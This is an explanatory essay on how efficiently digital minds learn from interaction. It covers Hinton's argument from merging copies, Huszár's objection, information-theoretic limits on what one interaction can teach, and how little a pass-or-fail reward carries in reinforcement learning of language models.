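# Whether digital minds can learn efficiently from interaction with the world, and how long the limits might last

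## Hinton's argument for digital minds and the objection to it

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, won the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. In the spring of 2023 he left Google and began to argue publicly that digital minds will probably overtake biological ones. His main reason was that many identical copies of a digital mind can each have their own experiences and then pool what they learned. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, replied in May 2023 that this advantage depends on how much each copy learns from each interaction. An interaction here means one exchange in which a system acts or asks a question and gets a response, such as a conversation, a move in a game, a task at work or an experiment. Huszár thought that language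 models in 2023 learned very little from each one.

The disagreement matters because a system that learned as much from a day's work as a person does, and did 10,000 days' work at once, would gain experience faster than any human profession has. If it learned almost nothing from each day's work, it would still depend on what people had already written down.

### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights help determine a model's output for a given input, according to NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and the internet. Hinton estimated that the large language models of 2023 had up to about a trillion weights. Everything a network retains from its training is in its weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies the knowledge.

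Training sets the weights in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Given the start of a sentence, the model predicts the next word, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. Pretraining produces a base model, which writes fluently and has some information about most subjects but is not yet trained for a particular task.

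Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers may use answers that show how to follow instructions, or radiological images if they want the model to read scans.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and receives a reward for each, a single number that rates the output. Training adjusts the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. This is the stage at which interaction enters training. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains that the earlier stages have fixed targets, whereas here the model improves through a loop of acting and getting a response.

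In-context learning does not change the model's weights. A user might type three words in an invented code along with their meanings, and the model will decode a fourth. What the model has learned is held in the conversation's text, which has a limited length, and does not carry over to a new conversation. When the text contains a few worked examples, researchers call this few-shot learning.

### The argument from copies

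Hinton made his case in several talks and interviews that spring. The most concise version is the abstract of his 25 May Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

The two paths are two ways to build a machine that learns. One would use analog hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages, and would let the learning procedure exploit each device's quirks. Such a machine could run on very little power, as the brain does. But its knowledge would work only on the device that learned it and would be lost when that device failed, which is why Hinton calls this computation mortal. Another device could acquire the knowledge only by imitating the first one's outputs, which Hinton likens to education, "a slow and painful process".

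The other path is digital. It takes far more energy and very precise manufacturing, but every chip carries out exactly the same computation. The same weights therefore produce the same behaviour on any suitable machine, and a developer can run as many copies of a model as the available hardware can hold.

Because the copies are identical, they can merge what they learn. Hinton described the mechanism in early May at EmTech Digital, a technology conference at which, as Sara Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management, he was "sounding the alarm". According to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he asked the audience to imagine 10,000 copies that each look at a different part of the data. Each copy computes how its weights should change in order to absorb what it has seen. The copies exchange these proposed changes, and every copy then applies the average:

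new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change 10,000) / 10,000

After this step all the copies are identical again, and each benefits from data it never saw. Developers already train large models in much this way, splitting the data among many chips. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a list of the connections that changed when one person learned quantum mechanics would be no use to a friend. Hinton told the BBC that the copies were like 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it" (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*).

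Hinton has held to this premise since. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract for a talk at MIT, he gave the pooling of weight changes as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. By June 2025, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he was claiming that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people do. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he gave some idea of where this figure comes from, saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they merge. That measures how much the copies can send to one another, but a trillion exchanged bits may contain very little that is new.

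Hinton's other premise is that digital machines have the better learning rule, backpropagation. At EmTech he explained it with a network that decides whether a picture shows a bird. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, reaches the network as 30,000 numbers. One layer of units might respond to edges. The next might respond to combinations of edges, such as two that meet at a sharp angle and could be a beak, or a ring of them that could be an eye. A further layer might respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions. Nobody could set all the weights between these units by hand, so the network starts with random ones. Given a picture of a bird, it might output 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, when the right answer is 1. Backpropagation works back through the layers from this error to find which way to change each weight to raise the output slightly,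 say to 0.501. All the weights then move slightly in those directions. After a great many pictures, the network has useful detectors for beaks and eyes that nobody designed.

Hinton thinks that the brain probably does not use backpropagation, and that backpropagation is better than whatever the brain does use. His evidence is that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. When the interviewer at EmTech asked what "better" meant, Hinton said that backpropagation can pack more information into only a few connections. He may well be right in that sense, but a learning rule can store knowledge very compactly and still require enormous numbers of examples to acquire it. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read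 in a lifetime.

From these premises Hinton concluded that large digital systems are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains, and that they could soon become much more intelligent than people. To illustrate the advantage, he compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. If the second doctor doesn't forget too much, they will have noticed trends that are not visible in a thousand cases.

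Pretraining supports the argument quite well. The text already exists, the copies can divide it among them, and the developer can use more passages and more computing if each passage teaches the model only a little. But Hinton said at EmTech that digital intelligence would first absorb everything people ever wrote, "in a fairly slow way", and would then get direct experience of the world and learn much faster. When asked whether the data might run out, he called that possibility "a ray of hope" but pointed to all the video that models had hardly begun to use. Video is also recorded, though, whereas direct experience has to happen before a model can learn from it. Huszár's objection concerns this step from recordings to experience.

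### Huszár's objection

Huszár replied in a blog post, *Mortal Komputation*, within days of the Cambridge lecture. He did not dispute that identical copies can merge their weight changes, but he argued that having many copies helps only if each learns enough from each interaction. Language models acquired what they knew through a very long series of tiny adjustments, and training on a single conversation would barely change the weights.

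One of his examples was a rule about apples and oranges. A person can learn such a rule by hearing it once and then apply it in situations the speaker never mentioned. To get the same rule into the weights of a 2023 model, a developer would have collected many sentences that illustrate it and fine-tuned the model on them. Researchers have since looked for ways to do this from a single statement of the rule.

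The example also counts against Hinton's description of human teaching. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that when one person tells another something, the listener's brain tries to work out how to change its connections so that it might have produced the same words. He admitted that this was "a rather simplistic model". If people learned only this way, a person would learn about as much from a sentence as a language model does in pretraining, where the sentence is one more example of which words follow which. But a person who understands a sentence that states a rule learns the rule, which may cover thousands of cases.

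Huszár's other example involved 10,000 physics teachers. A model with a copy in front of each teacher could take 10,000 lessons in the time a student takes one. Whether it learns more than the student depends on how a lesson changes a copy's weights. If the student understands the explanation, while the copy only becomes slightly more likely to use the teacher's wording, the model could learn less from 10,000 lessons than the student does from one.

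He presented all this as a limit of the methods then in use, and he allowed that it might pass quickly. The objection is therefore compatible with Hinton's conclusion in the long run. The objection is that the conclusion does not follow from copying alone. It also depends on a premise about how much digital minds learn from each interaction, and in 2023 that premise looked false.

Huszár also doubted the premise about backpropagation. Hinton wrote in his abstract that backpropagation scales better than any procedure "yet found" for analog hardware. Nobody knows what procedure the brain uses, so it may be better than anything researchers have tried.

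### Hinton's answer

Hinton had addressed the speed of human learning before Huszár's post appeared. *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google (MIT Technology Review)* (GAI.T & a.k.a Chonkko, 2023) collects the main quotations from his 2 May interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he recalled that people had seemed to have "some kind of magic". He said the argument for faster human learning collapses as soon as someone trains a large language model to do something new, because the model "can learn new tasks extremely quickly". When a pretrained model is compared with a human on such a task, "the human's edge vanishes".

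He returned to the point on 7 October, in a panel discussion recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). He argued that researchers who thought the brain more efficient with data had wrongly compared what an MIT undergraduate can learn from a few examples with what a blank network can learn from the same few. The undergraduate starts with a very rich prior, meaning a great deal of knowledge and many well-founded assumptions about what the answer could look like. A pretrained model also has a prior, and he said that when it is compared with the undergraduate on a new task, there is "not nearly so much difference in statistical efficiency".

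The correction is fair, and any comparison of machines with people has to take it into account. But Hinton's October version is weaker than his May version, because "not nearly so much difference" still allows for some difference. He offered no measurement either time.

A more serious difficulty is that few-shot learning, the evidence Hinton cites, ordinarily takes place in context, while the mechanism that lets copies pool their knowledge works on weights. If 10,000 copies of an assistant each work out during a conversation what their own customer wants, each may have learned as fast as a person would, but their weights haven't changed, so there is nothing to average. The copies could leave notes for one another, which other copies would have to read and fit into their context. That is still a quick way to share, but it is closer to people writing things down than to the merging of minds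 Hinton described. To get the full benefit of both fast learning and pooled knowledge, a developer needs a way to turn what a copy learns in context into changes to its weights.

At the same panel, Hinton said that AI had yet to adopt fast weights, an idea from neuroscience in which some connections change quickly to suit the case at hand. The obstacle was hardware, because chips owe much of their speed to applying one set of weights to many inputs at once, which they could not do if each input had its own fast weights. He thought fast weights might arrive with different hardware, perhaps hardware that stores weights as conductances, a physical property of the components. Such hardware would be closer to his analog path, where copying is hard, so some ways of learning more from each interaction may make the result harder to share.

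Others doubt that few-shot learning is learning at all. According to the textbook Deep Learning with Python, language models acquire no new skills from the examples in a prompt. The examples only help them retrieve a suitable program from the millions of small text-processing programs they collected during pretraining. Hinton could accept much of this description, because a store of ready-made procedures is a large part of a rich prior, and the undergraduate has one too. The two views differ on tasks that resemble nothing in the training data. If models only retrieve, they should no longer appear to learn quickly on such tasks, which are the ones where experience of the world would be most valuable.

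### The arithmetic of copies

How much each copy needs to learn from an interaction depends on how many copies there are. If 10,000 copies have one interaction each, and each learns a thousandth of what a person would, together they learn as much as ten people (10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10). They are somewhat better off than ten people, who would still have to teach one another what they had found out. In general, if each of N copies learns a fraction f of what a person would, together they learn as much as N × f people, which is less than one person if f is below 1/N.

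| Learned per interaction (person = 1) | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
| 1/1,000 | 10 people | 1,000 people |
| 1/10,000 | 1 person | 100 people |
| 1/100,000 | a tenth of a person | 10 people |

The table partly supports both men. Poor learning can cancel the advantage of having 10,000 copies, as Huszár said. But a developer can make up for poor learning with more copies. A chatbot that holds a million conversations at once can learn a hundred times less from each than one that holds 10,000, and still learn as much in total.

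Hinton's example of doctors is a favourable case for digital minds. If a system learns a thousandth as much from each patient as a human doctor does, it learns as much from 100 million patients as a doctor would from 100,000, or as a hundred doctors would from a thousand each. This calculation probably underestimates what the system learns. A disease that affects one person in a million will almost certainly not appear among a thousand patients, but the system would see about a hundred cases and could begin to find what they have in common. Medicine suits copies of a digital mind because there are many patients, they differ from one another, and none has to wait until the system has learned from the previous one.

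The calculation also assumes that the copies' updates merge without loss, which averaging does not guarantee. If one copy's experience calls for increasing a weight by 0.2, and the experiences of the other 9,999 have no bearing on that weight, the average increase is 0.00002. Engineers can compensate with larger steps, but only up to a point, because larger steps also magnify the errors in every copy's update. If one copy's experience calls for +0.2 and another's for −0.2, the two average to zero and both lessons are lost. Averaging therefore works best for regularities that many copies encounter, such as the grammar of a language, and worst for a fact that only one copy encountered, which is the case in Hinton's picture of 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them has learned it.

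Some experience comes from a single source, so extra copies of a model can't gather more of it, and what matters is how much the model learns from each interaction. A new employee who looks after one client might talk to that client five times a week. A model in the same job has the same five conversations, and its 9,999 other copies have none, because no other client has the same history and habits. If the model learns a thousandth of a unit from each conversation, it needs 1,000 of them to learn what the employee learned from the first, which takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. A model apprenticed to the last master of a craft would face the same limit.

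Copies also lose their advantage when steps have to follow one another. Suppose that a physics course has 100 lessons, and that each makes sense only to someone who has mastered the one before. A student finishes in 100 lessons. 10,000 copies of a model, each with its own teacher, can take the first lesson at once, and if different teachers' explanations add up, 1,000 of those lessons are enough to master it. The other 9,000 are wasted, since no copy is ready for the next lesson yet. The course still takes 100 rounds, so the copies progress only as fast as one student, even though they could in principle learn as much per round as ten. If each copy learned only a hundred-thousandth of a unit per lesson, the model would need ten rounds for each lesson and would take ten times as long as the student. Research often has to proceed in sequence too, because researchers need the result of one experiment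 to choose the next.

Finally, the copies may all learn the same thing. If the 10,000 calls that reach a help line one morning concern only three problems, the copies need about 3,000 calls to master all three and learn nothing from the other 7,000. They end up with three units instead of the ten that the simple sum predicts. If every copy watches the same recorded lecture, all 10,000 compute an identical change to their weights. The average of identical changes is that same change, so the model learns a thousandth of a unit while using 10,000 times as much computing as one copy would. Developers can avoid some of this waste if they can find enough different work for the copies.

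## What it means to learn efficiently from an interaction

To say that a copy learns a thousandth as much from a lesson as a student does, we need a way to measure what one lesson teaches. Learning per interaction is how much one interaction improves a system's later performance. With a digital mind, an experimenter can measure this quite directly. She takes two identical copies of a customer-service assistant, lets one have a certain conversation, and then gives both the same 100 problems. If the copy that had the conversation solves 62 and the other solves 60, the conversation improved performance by two problems in 100. The result depends on which problems she chose and how long she waited before the test, so she has to report both.

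Learning per interaction differs from sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People usually quote sample efficiency for a whole training run, which makes it an average. Suppose a program becomes an expert at a video game after a million practice games. It may have used the first 990,000 to learn that the shapes on the screen are objects and that some are dangerous, and learned everything else in the last 10,000. Someone who wants to teach it a second, similar game cares mostly about how efficiently it learned in those last 10,000 games.

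Efficient use of computing power is different from efficient use of data. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, point out that computing power and model size limit a program that practises in a simulation, because more experience is always available. In a real environment, data is often scarce. A simulated chess game takes a fraction of a second, while a field trial of a new crop takes a season, so a method that uses many more trials to save computing power may be sensible for chess but useless for farming.

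Retention is the ability to keep what one has learned. An assistant can learn a lot from an interaction without retaining any of it. For example, it may pick up a customer's preferences within a minute and follow them perfectly for the rest of the conversation, but have lost them by the next day.

Generalisation is the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. A model that memorises the answer to one exam question gets much better at that question but no better at the rest of the subject. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. This definition includes generalisation and also separates learning from skill. A chess program whose weights no longer change may beat every human player while learning nothing from its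 games.

### The entropy limit

Information theory gives an upper limit on what an interaction can teach. It measures uncertainty by entropy. If an unknown X can take various values, each with a probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise. When all outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes, so a number picked at random from 1 to 1,024 has an entropy of ten bits.

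Suppose a learner has to find that number by asking yes-or-no questions. The information an answer O gives about X is the amount by which it reduces the uncertainty about X, and there are two equivalent ways to write it:

information gained = H(X) − H(X|O) = H(O) − H(O|X)

Here H(X|O) is the uncertainty left about X once the learner knows O, and H(O|X) is the uncertainty left about O for someone who knows X. H(O|X) can't be negative, so on average an observation reduces the learner's uncertainty about X by at most the observation's own entropy. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most one bit. Any learner, including a superintelligence, needs ten bits here, so it needs at least ten answers on average. A lucky first guess, such as "Is it 417?", can end the game in one answer, but it is right in only one game out of 1,024.

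Ten answers are also enough, because the learner can ask whether the number is above 512 and then halve the remaining range with each further question. *Information theory and coding* (Sutera, 2019) demonstrates the same game with the numbers from 0 to 63, which takes six questions. The web page *twenty questions* puts the entropy of a fairly large English dictionary at about 19 bits, so twenty good questions can find any word in it.

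A learner gets much less information from bad questions. If it tries the numbers one by one, the first answer is almost certain to be no and gives about 0.01 bits on average, and the search takes about 512 guesses. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that a learner who chooses what to explore could in theory be exponentially more sample-efficient than one who trains on whatever data arrives, although it finds no gain that large in the choices children actually make. A learner also gets less information from unreliable answers. If 11% of the answers are wrong at random, each gives at most about half a bit, so the learner needs at least twice as many.

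The limit is much looser when the response can be richer than yes or no. Someone who says "It's 417" supplies all ten bits in one interaction. Entropy therefore limits a digital mind much less when it gets a full explanation than when it gets a single pass or fail, as in much of reinforcement learning.

### What to seek and what to keep

A real environment contains far more bits of information than any learner could use. Lu and colleagues treat the whole environment as the unknown to be learned. A program that knows it faces one of 16 arcade games needs at most four bits to identify the game. A robot that might work in any physical setting would need an enormous or infinite number of bits to identify its environment, more than it could gather or store.

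Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that a designer choose what the system should retain, which they call the environment proxy, and what it should seek to learn, which they call the learning target. A program that learns arcade games from video might retain only an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. The learning target should be even smaller, because a system doesn't need to understand every dangerous place it could simply avoid. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which irrelevant but ever-changing patterns, like those on a noisy television, distracted a program built to be curious. Such a program may take in many bits per interaction without getting better at its task.

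They also derive a limit on what learning costs. Regret is the reward a system misses, in total, because it didn't behave optimally from the start. In a simplified form of their result,

regret ≤ √(B × G × T) + regret of the target behaviour

B is the number of bits in the learning target, and T is the number of steps. G, the information ratio, is the square of how much less reward the system expects at each step than the target behaviour would earn, divided by the information it gains in that step. A target with 100 times as many bits makes the first term ten times as large. A cruder target makes the first term smaller, but it may lead to worse behaviour, which makes the second term larger.

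Their analysis also allows for steps that teach nothing by themselves. A robot that crosses a building to reach a locked archive may learn nothing on the way but a lot once inside. An experimenter who scored each step separately would give all the credit to the last one, so for such tasks it makes more sense to treat the whole trip as the interaction.

### Limits and shortfalls

The entropy limit applies to brains and computers alike. Huszár's objection was that language models fell far short of it.

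*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous AI researcher, distinguishes between lacking the information to solve a problem and lacking the time to compute the answer. If someone has three siblings and says only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. A map of 200 cities contains everything one needs to find the shortest route through them all, but trying every route would take far longer than the age of the universe. The essay disputes a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It questions whether three frames contain enough information, and argues that even if they did, no real system could extract it so fast.

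A learner can fail because the information is missing or because extracting it would take too much computing. Neither reason applies to Huszár's example of the rule about apples and oranges. The sentence contains enough information for a listener who knows the language, and a brain can extract it in seconds. If a model also knows the language but still gets almost nothing from the sentence, the problem is how it learns. Better methods could fix that problem, but they could not raise the entropy limit.

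### Why the prior has to be stated

Suppose a second learner plays the number game and knows from the start that the number is a multiple of 64. Only 16 numbers are possible, so four questions are enough. The first learner uses the same halving procedure but needs ten. We therefore can't say how sample-efficient the procedure is without specifying what the learner knew beforehand.

A prior can also slow a learner down. A third learner thinks there is an even chance that the number is 417 and asks about that first. One question is enough if the hunch is right, but if it is wrong, 1,023 numbers remain and the learner may need 11 questions in all. *On the Measure of Intelligence* concludes from the No Free Lunch theorem that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it. It also warns that developers can reach any level of performance on a task by building in enough knowledge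 of it, so a fair comparison needs learners with similar priors and experience.

Samuel Knoche applied the point to neural networks in a 2026 LessWrong essay, arguing that the same network design can look "astronomically inefficient" when it starts from random weights and remarkably efficient when it starts from a strong pretrained model. People also become much slower at a new task when experimenters make their prior knowledge useless.

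It isn't always obvious what to count as prior and what to count as learning. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* describes a hypothetical network whose random starting weights happen, by extraordinary luck, to match those of a fully trained model. Everything it knew would be prior, although it would behave exactly like a model that had learned the same things from trillions of words. Where to draw the line depends on the question. A company that wants to teach a pretrained model a client's habits can treat pretraining as part of the prior, because it is already done. A scientist who wants to know whether backpropagation learns better than the brain has to count the trillions of words, but she must also count a person's childhood and decide whether and how to count evolution.

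### Three hard cases

A manager tells a new employee once that every invoice above £10,000 needs a second signature. If the employee had thought 1,024 different rules equally likely, the sentence gave her ten bits of information, but she can apply it to thousands of later invoices. Bits therefore don't measure how useful a lesson is. One sentence is enough because she already knows what invoices and signatures are. She would have learned nothing if she had already known the rule. If she forgets it in a month, she still learned it but didn't retain it.

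Now suppose that the manager tells an AI assistant, which writes the rule in a notes file and reads the file before each task. Its weights haven't changed, so whether it has learned depends on whether the file counts as part of the system. If it does, the system handles later invoices better because of one interaction, which meets the definition. Lu and colleagues count a program's stored records of recent experience, along with its weights, as part of what it knows, which supports including the file. But the assistant must find the right note at the right moment and reread it each time. Some of what people learn at work, such as a sense of which clients are about to leave, is also hard to write down.

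The hardest case is a program that needs few real games but a great many imagined ones. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules and about 44 million games against itself. In 2021, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, considered a hypothetical version that needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and could play the rest "in its head". He wrote that he would find that interesting, but "I still care about the 40,000,000 number", because it is an important part of how such systems work.

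Byrnes repeated the remark in 2026, in reply to Knoche, and added that someone who plays chess in their head is mostly not attending to anything else, so imagined experience replaces real experience. He accepted that imagined games are valuable to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, but thought them "somewhat off-topic" in a comparison of people with current AI. Another commenter suggested that people might run such simulations subconsciously and very fast, but Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible.

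Imagined games also seem to conflict with the entropy limit. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe that in ordinary information theory a fixed procedure can't add information to what it starts with. AlphaZero started with the rules and a short learning program, so by that measure it learned next to nothing, although its weights hold megabytes of chess knowledge. They attribute this discrepancy to the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power. A mind with that power could deduce the best move in every position from the rules alone, but any other mind can learn something new from the results of a long computation.

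Finzi and colleagues tested how much can be learned from computation alone, using rows of 64 cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. They ran three such rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the model soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With another, the results looked random and the model made no progress. With the third, it kept improving and learned a good deal of structure. A limited mind can therefore learn a lot from imagined experience if the patterns in it are neither trivial nor too hard to find. The entropy limit still applies to what the program can find out about the rules from real games, but not to what it can work out once it knows them.

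*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system of this kind. The researchers gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and five recorded games, and it wrote a simulator in code. A search program then ran 1,000 simulations before each move. This system beat Gemini choosing its own moves in all five games that had no hidden information, including a chess variant the researchers had invented so that Gemini could not have read about it. Gemini did worse at simulating gin rummy, and its code was still wrong after 500 calls to the model.

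A simulator may also have gaps that testing doesn't reveal. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the method with noughts and crosses and Connect Four, and argues that a simulator can accurately predict randomly played games but still be inadequate for playing well. If a rule almost never matters in random play, the simulator may omit it, and the rule will then be missing from millions of imagined games.

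The number of real games shows how long a learner must spend interacting with the world, which matters most when each game is slow or expensive. The number of imagined games shows how much computing the learner uses, and any claim that a program learns as a person does must include it.

Under these definitions, the claim that digital minds learn too little from interaction can mean four things. The first is that the rewards in reinforcement learning contain too little information to teach much per attempt. The second is that people learn far more than digital minds from the same amount of experience. The third is that models learn well enough during a task but fail to keep what they learned after deployment. The fourth is that some knowledge can come only from the world, at the speed the world supplies it, so even a perfect learner would have to wait.

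## How much a reward can teach

When developers use reinforcement learning to train language models in mathematics and programming, the reward is usually a pass or a fail. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that this reward carries so little information that training on long tasks must be extremely inefficient. Yet this kind of training has made models much better at both subjects, and most of the debate since has been about how such inefficient training could produce such large improvements.

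### Training on verdicts

The method needs tasks whose answers a program can check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the examples of code that must pass a set of tests and a mathematical answer that must match the correct one exactly. Developers usually start with a model they have already fine-tuned on worked examples, so that it succeeds at least some of the time.

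The model gets a problem and writes several complete attempts at it, typically eight or more according to *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, a project page for one of the newer methods. Each attempt is an episode, which runs from the problem to the reward and may contain many pages of reasoning. The attempts differ because the model picks each token, meaning a word or part of a word, partly at random. A checker then gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A popular algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each reward with the average for the group:

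advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Then the model moves on to new problems.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model reasons perfectly for ten pages and makes a mistake in the last line, training discourages all ten pages. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

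### Ord's argument

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord points out that a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model the correct token after every prediction.

Ord estimated the difference per token. A model like GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. The figure falls to about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of pretraining, when the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. As a rough check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights, which could store about 30 trillion bits, and that it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token.

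For reinforcement learning, Ord started from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With at most one bit from each attempt, the model gets no more than about 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, Ord guessed that an attempt would need about a million tokens, which makes the gap 100 times wider. Because longer attempts need more computing, the information per unit of computing keeps falling as tasks get longer. Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who points out that a model learning from month-long projects would progress slowly, at one bit per month.

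*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, does a similar calculation for whole training runs. It reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem. That makes 5.3 million verdicts and at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, which is smaller than many phone photos.

If so little information comes in, a model shouldn't need many weights to store it. The company tested this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. It trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits. Training an adapter with only 3 million weights worked as well as training the full model. This fits Ord's argument, but it only shows that the adapter had enough room, not how many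 of the bits it used.

### When most attempts fail

A verdict carries a full bit only when a pass and a fail are equally likely. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, refined the argument by working out what happens otherwise. If a model passes with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward carries an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, as for a fair coin, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. If the model is instead shown an answer to which it gave a probability of 0.01, it gains −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much.

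The two figures are not quite comparable, because 6.6 bits is the surprise of one particular outcome and 0.08 bits is an average over a pass and a fail. But the comparison is exact if the model considers 100 answers equally likely. Seeing the right answer then always gives it 6.6 bits, while trying one answer and learning whether it is right gives it 0.08 bits on average. If there are only two possible answers, both methods give the same amount of information, because learning that one is wrong reveals the other.

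| Pass rate | Bits from one verdict | Bits from seeing the answer, if all answers are equally likely | Chance that eight attempts all get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 99% |

With a pass rate of 1 in 100, then, GRPO gets no learning signal from 92% of the groups. The same is true with a pass rate of 99 in 100, where each attempt also provides only 0.08 bits. Ord notes that many practical uses require a model to succeed even more often than that.

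Developers can avoid much of this by choosing problems of medium difficulty, because a verdict carries at least 0.72 bits when the pass rate is between 20% and 80%. In games, a program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, without anyone adjusting the difficulty.

Patel thought that most training would still happen at very low pass rates, because raising the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 should take about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Some of his readers replied that the known scaling laws describe how errors shrink, which would mean that much more of the computing is needed at high pass rates. In practice, developers use pretraining and fine-tuning to get past the lowest pass rates, and begin reinforcement learning once the model sometimes succeeds.

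### What a bit is worth

Ord acknowledged that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether one has succeeded is almost always useful, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use to anyone, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a researcher who at first agreed with Ord, argues that this is the main reason reinforcement learning works. Pretraining provides far more bits, but few of them concern any particular task, and the rest act as noise. According to the essay, reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. If each step had 512 attempts, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, ten steps would supply at most 5,120 bits.

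Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give striking evidence for this view in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion weights by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. They suggest that worked solutions don't indicate which of their features matter, so a model trained to imitate them has to store the incidental wording along with the method. By contrast, rewards are correlated only with the features that matter.

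A message of just 26 bytes, or 208 bits, was enough to improve this model a great deal. This was possible because the model had so little left to learn. It could already solve three quarters of the problems, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar ones in pretraining. The essay likewise argues that reinforcement learning works when a model is only a few bits away from the behaviour it needs, and that it could never teach a model a language from scratch.

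Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a task on which models learned almost nothing from rewards. The task was to diagnose simulated faults in the training of AI systems. After fine-tuning on 1,200 worked examples, the model scored 0.785 on the hard problems. After 15 steps of reinforcement learning without the examples, it scored 0.314, compared with 0.311 before training. Fifteen steps is a short run, but 60 steps after fine-tuning also produced no detectable improvement on problems of the same kind. Most of the remaining errors were identical in every attempt, so attempts at the same problem tended to get the same reward.

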